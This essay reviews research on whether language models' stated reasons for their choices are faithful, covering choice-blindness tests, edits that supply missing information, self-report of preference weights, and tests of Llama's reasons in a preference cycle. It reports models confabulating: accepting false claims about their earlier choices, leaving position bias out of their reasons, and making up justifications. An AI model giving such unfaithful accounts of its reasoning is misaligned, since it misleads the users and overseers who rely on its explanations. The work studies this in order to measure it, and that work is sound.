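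A model can also score high when its explanations omit something important. In one question, a rich man checks the temperature of an oven and a low-income man asks for help with measurements, and the model is asked which of them is generally incompetent. For GPT-3.5, changing the men's wealth had an effect of 0.28, not much less than the 0.37 for changing their actions. Its explanations always mentioned the men's actions but mentioned their wealth only 2% of the time. GPT-3.5 still scored 0.72 because the concept it mentioned most was also the one with the largest effect.

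This method can test only concepts that are in the question. It wouldn't reveal that a model favours whichever option comes second, or that it has assumed something the question doesn't mention. Both are among the main possible causes of a preference cycle.

### Explaining the wrong choice

In the choice-blindness experiments, people explained choices they hadn't made. Wu (2026) ran a version of this test on 15 language models in *Aligning to Illusions*, asking each model which of two responses was better and then calmly telling it that it had preferred the other one. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 corrected the false statement 99 times out of 100. In one case where it didn't, it had first called response A unhelpful and repetitive, but after being told it had preferred A, it praised A as focused and clear.

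In the main experiment, nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. Models were more likely to accept it when their original preference was weak. Open pressure was much more effective. When Wu told the models their actual choice but pressed them to change it, the median model did so 91.4% of the time.

The models' first answers were still in the conversation, so the models could detect the false statement just by reading those answers. Wu tested how much this mattered by having the models first give only a label, without reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted the false statement 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Wu concludes that detection depends on shallow text matching, but acceptance rose significantly in only four of the 15 models, and six still detected nearly every false statement. Even perfect detection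 would show only that a model can find its earlier choice, not that it can accurately explain that choice.

A model may also defend an answer just because it gave that answer. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) shows that a model tends to stick to its earlier answer when that answer is visible. This tendency disappeared when the researchers said that the answer came from a different model. The model then changed its mind 33.2% of the time, compared with 31.3% when it couldn't see the earlier answer. A researcher could therefore reduce the pressure to justify a choice by attributing it to another model and asking what might explain it.

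### Supplying what the model says is missing

The most direct test of a stated reason is to change what it refers to. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, gave small, openly available models factual questions with several candidate answers, each with a short profile. The model chose a candidate, named one it had ruled out, and stated what was missing from that candidate's profile. Rastogi then added a sentence with the missing information and asked again.

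In one case, Llama 3.1 8B had to pick which of two films had the director who died later. It chose one film and ruled out another, *The Hole in the Wall*, giving as its reason that the profile didn't include the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence about the director dying in 2010, the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence. It didn't switch when he added an irrelevant sentence of similar length, or when he added either sentence to a film it hadn't mentioned. The added date was false, but that doesn't matter here, because the model's stated objection was only that the profile lacked one.

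This reason passed the test, but the overall results are mixed. When three models chose among four candidates, adding the missing fact led them to choose the rejected candidate more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did (odds ratio 3.57, 95% interval 1.54 to 8.26). The effect wasn't significant when the same models chose among six candidates, or in three other models. The fact and the irrelevant sentence also differed in fluency and other respects, so Rastogi doesn't claim to have shown that the fact's content caused the effect.

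The clearest result was that the same irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often in the rejected candidate's profile than in the profile of a candidate the model hadn't mentioned. Rastogi found no support for the obvious explanation, which is that a model names its second choice and almost any change can move that candidate into first place. But he could test this properly in only one model, with very few informative cases. Whatever the explanation, an edit that changes the choice doesn't confirm the stated reason unless it has more effect than an irrelevant edit in the same place.

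In about 32% of the specific complaints, the supposedly missing information was in the profile. These reasons were false, but a model that misread the profile could still have acted on its mistake.

### When a model knows what it weighs

The best evidence in favour of models' reports comes from Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a flat. For each character, they drew five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the options, such as floor area or ceiling height. The character always preferred the option with the higher total,

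w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅a₅,

where aᵢ is the option's value on attribute i and wᵢ is the weight. The models saw 50 choices by each character but never the weights themselves.

The researchers then used 5,000 new choices to estimate the weights the models were applying, and separately asked the models to report those weights. No conversation contained both a choice and a report, so a model couldn't infer the weights from its own choices. It couldn't guess them from common sense either, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

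| Correlation between reported and estimated weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the training on choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on the characters' choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training in reporting weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The last row shows each model's results on characters whose weights it hadn't practised reporting. This training also helped with 100 new characters, for whom the models had to rely on their existing ideas of what each would want. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model.

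The models clearly had some information about how they chose. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models got it by introspection, since training on the choices might also have taught them to describe those choices. A correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variation unexplained. Like the reports that Morris and colleagues collected from people, the models' reports cover many choices together, not any particular one.

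Fixed attribute weights can't produce a cycle, so even a perfect report of them would describe only the transitive part of a model's behaviour. The report could still help identify the choice that doesn't fit. If the reported weights predict A over B, B over C and A over C, but the model chooses C over A, something other than those weights affected that choice.

Plunkett and colleagues also describe an experiment by Binder and colleagues (2024), who trained models to predict their own answers. Each model predicted its own answers better than other models could, which suggests that it had information about itself that the others lacked. But a model can predict its answer by working it out in the usual way and describing the result. This doesn't require any information about why it would give that answer.

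Lindsey (2025) tested something closer to introspection by inserting a concept into a model's internal activity and checking whether the model noticed. According to Wu, even the best models succeeded only about 20% of the time. This is evidence of a limited, unreliable ability to detect internal states, and detecting a concept is much less than knowing that it caused a choice.

The most relevant negative result is from Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*. They asked models whether a particular change to a prompt would alter their behaviour, and ran the experiment to find the correct answer. Training on such experiments made the models much better at these predictions. But when they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and about each other, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own. There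 was therefore no sign that a model had an advantage in predicting its own behaviour.

This doesn't directly contradict Binder and colleagues, because predicting an answer is easier than predicting what would change it. But the harder task is more relevant to explaining a choice. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words. The explanations helped weaker models predict what a change would do, but misled stronger ones because they were often specific, confident and wrong.

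### The reasons in the Llama cycle

Ensign found a cycle in Llama 3.2 1B and lists a reason for each choice. The model favoured "a problem" over "night" as more specific, "night" over "a party" as easier to explain, and "a party" over "a problem" as tangible rather than too open-ended. She puts "reasons" in quotation marks, adds a question mark after the first reason, and doesn't describe how she obtained them. They are probably explanations the model gave after choosing.

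The reasons could all be true, even though they seem to conflict. If "specific" means "not open-ended", the first and last reasons imply that the party question is the most specific, followed by the problem question and then the night question. The model might prefer the more specific question unless the other is much easier to explain. If the night question were slightly easier than the problem question, and the problem question slightly easier than the party question, only the difference between the night and party questions might be large enough to outweigh specificity. Fred's choice of lunch has the same structure, with taste in place of specificity and price in place of ease.

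We can partly check this by asking the model, in separate conversations, which question in each pair is easier to explain. The rule requires "a problem" to rank between the other two. If the model rated it the hardest, night would have a larger advantage in ease over a problem than over a party, and the rule would favour night in both pairs. Finding the required order would be consistent with the rule, but it wouldn't show that the model had followed it.

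The model's stated reasons all omit a much better-supported cause, its strong bias towards the second question. If coming second added 1 to a question's score, for example, the model would choose "a problem" over "night" about 76% of the time when it came second and 30% when it came first, which gives the 53% average. Position would then change the probability by 46 percentage points, while the content of the questions would move the average only three points away from an even split. "A problem is more specific" would at best accurately explain those three points.

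### Testing one of Llama's reasons

The last reason is a good one to test because it implies a clear prediction. If the model prefers "a party" because "a problem" is too open-ended, narrowing the question about a problem should weaken that preference. The researcher can read the probabilities of the two letters directly, but should still try several wordings.

The first test of a stated reason is to swap the order of the two questions and ask for a reason each time. If the model chooses whichever question comes second and never mentions position in its reasons, they omit what decided those choices. A stated reason could still correctly explain the small preference that remains after averaging over both orders. If the model chooses the same question in both orders, position doesn't explain the choice, and the stated reason may be correct.

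Next, the researcher copies the conversation, changes the model's choice to "a problem", and asks why it chose that. If the model gives a good reason, this would show that it can produce a reason for whichever letter is recorded as its answer, so having a reason is no evidence of what caused the choice. The original reason could still be true, because each question may have real advantages. It would be more damaging if the model now said that "a party" was more open-ended, since it would have reversed its description of the questions to suit the letter.

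Another useful check is to give the same conversation to a different model and ask it what explains Llama's choice. If the other model gives the same reason just as often, an outsider could have guessed everything in Llama's answer, though the answer may still be correct.

Suppose a model says it chose "a party" over "a problem" because the question about a problem was more open-ended. A researcher can test this reason by adding "Use the dictionary definition" to that question, which makes it much less open-ended. In a control version, the researcher instead adds "Use ordinary British spelling", which is the same length but shouldn't narrow the question. If the reason is faithful, the first sentence should make the model more likely to choose "a problem", and by more than the second does.

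The same edit also tests the first reason. If the model favoured "a problem" over "night" because the phrase was more specific, making it even more specific should strengthen that preference. If the edit affects the choice against "a party" but not the choice against "night", specificity is a doubtful explanation for the second choice.

A dictionary definition may also make the question easier to answer, and the model gave ease as its reason for preferring night to a party. A second edit should therefore narrow the question without making it easier, perhaps by limiting it to unsolved problems in geometry. Specificity is the better explanation if both edits make "a problem" more popular, while ease is more likely if only the dictionary definition does.

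| Test | Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the order | the second question wins each time, with a new reason | position decided the choices, and the reasons omit it |
| Swap the order | the same question wins both times | position doesn't explain the choice |
| Ask for reasons for the option not chosen | a good reason based on another feature | the original reason may be true, but giving it is no evidence that it caused the choice |
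| Ask for reasons for the option not chosen | the same feature, now credited to the other option | the model fits its description to the letter in the transcript |
| Change the cited feature | a larger effect than the irrelevant sentence has | the feature can influence this choice, so the reason may well be faithful |
| Change the cited feature | no larger effect than the irrelevant sentence has | the reason is probably not faithful |

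The researcher should measure the choice before asking for reasons. Reasoning first can change the choices, as it did for GPT-4-Turbo in Xu and colleagues' study. Arcuschin and colleagues found that with 1,024 tokens for thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes declined to answer for lack of information, but with up to 64,000 it made up reasons for a Yes or a No. If Llama's probabilities change when it has to give reasons first, the reasons are for a new choice and may be unrelated to the original one.

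It is still useful to run a separate set of conversations in which the model gives its reasons before it chooses. If the cycle disappears, giving reasons first led the model to compare the questions more consistently, at least with those wordings. If the cycle remains, the researcher can edit the reasons before the model answers and see whether the choice changes to match. That test would show whether the reasons affect the choice in these conversations, but not what produced the cycle when the model answered with a single letter.

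A faithful reason may also be too weak to explain the cycle. The model favours "a party" over "a problem" by only about 53% to 47%. If narrowing the question about a problem reduced the 53% to 52%, and the irrelevant sentence had no effect, open-endedness would have influenced the choice, but the cycle would remain. To explain the cycle, narrowing the question would have to reduce the share for "a party" to 50% or below.
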